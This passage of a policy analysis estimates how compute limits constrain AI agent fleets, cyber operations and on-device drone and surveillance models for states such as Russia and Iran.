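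Counting chips can hide how quickly older chips fall behind newer ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* examined a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, which the Trump administration later dropped. The rule shut out Russia, Iran and North Korea and limited most other countries to 49,901 H100-equivalents each through 2027, to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier. That limit is about the same as the top estimate for Russia. CSIS calculated that it would allow only about 13,000 GB300s, because each counts as several H100s. Measured by the number of agents they can run, 50,000 H200s match even fewer GB300s, between about 1,200 and 7,800.

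For Russia, Somala's argument therefore mostly implies a limit on how ambitious its use of AI can be. Tens of thousands of old chips could run a useful fleet of AI agents for the security services, but they would add little to an economy of Russia's size and would not help it catch up in AI. For Iran, inference capacity is more like an ordinary military asset, to be rationed among a few users and protected from air strikes.

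### Concentrating on a few targets

The usual reply is that a weaker state can choose where to compete. Suppose its rival has 100 times as much compute but spreads it evenly over 1,000 networks it must protect. Each network then gets a tenth as much compute as the weaker state has in total, so the weaker state has a tenfold advantage if it uses all its compute to attack one of them. Withers's point that attackers spend only on the targets they choose relies on the same arithmetic.

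This advantage depends on surprise. A defender that learns which network is under attack can move a tenth of its compute there within minutes and have ten times as much as the attacker. Compute is much easier to move than soldiers or ships, so concentration may work for a shorter time than it does in conventional war. The state also has to pick a target that is worth the effort and within its model's abilities.

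A state can also concentrate its computing power in a short period. Russia could take half of its civilian accelerators for a week at the start of a war, five times as many as its services could probably claim permanently. The state that starts the war can choose which week, though its rival would probably take civilian accelerators too once the fighting began.

Concentrating computing power on a few days or a few problems helps least with the broad, continuous work that distinguishes a standing fleet of agents from a short campaign. A security service cannot pick a few targets if it wants to watch its whole population or has to read every intercepted message on the day it arrives. A mid-tier state can compete with a much richer one for a few days or on a few problems, but it will have to leave part of its routine work to people, smaller models or simple keyword searches.

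### Models on drones and other devices

Some autonomous systems hardly use data centres. A drone that recognises a vehicle and steers towards it needs a small image-recognition model, which can run on a module such as the Jetson Orin that Sokolov found in a Russian reconnaissance drone. The operator has to train the model once on larger machines. After that, each drone carries its own compute, so the supply of data-centre accelerators doesn't limit how many drones the state can run, though a shortage of modules, motors or explosives might.

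Small language models can also run on such devices. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. A module that reads its memory at 100 gigabytes per second can generate at most about 25 tokens per second with this model, which is enough to summarise camera footage or follow a spoken order. Jamming the radio link does not disable a model that runs on board.

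Puri expected limits on compute to help against drone swarms. They would help against a swarm coordinated by a large model in a data centre, but much less against drones that make their own decisions. Similarly, if each surveillance camera can recognise faces itself and sends only the matches to the police, the state needs accelerators only for the small share of footage that someone wants to examine further.
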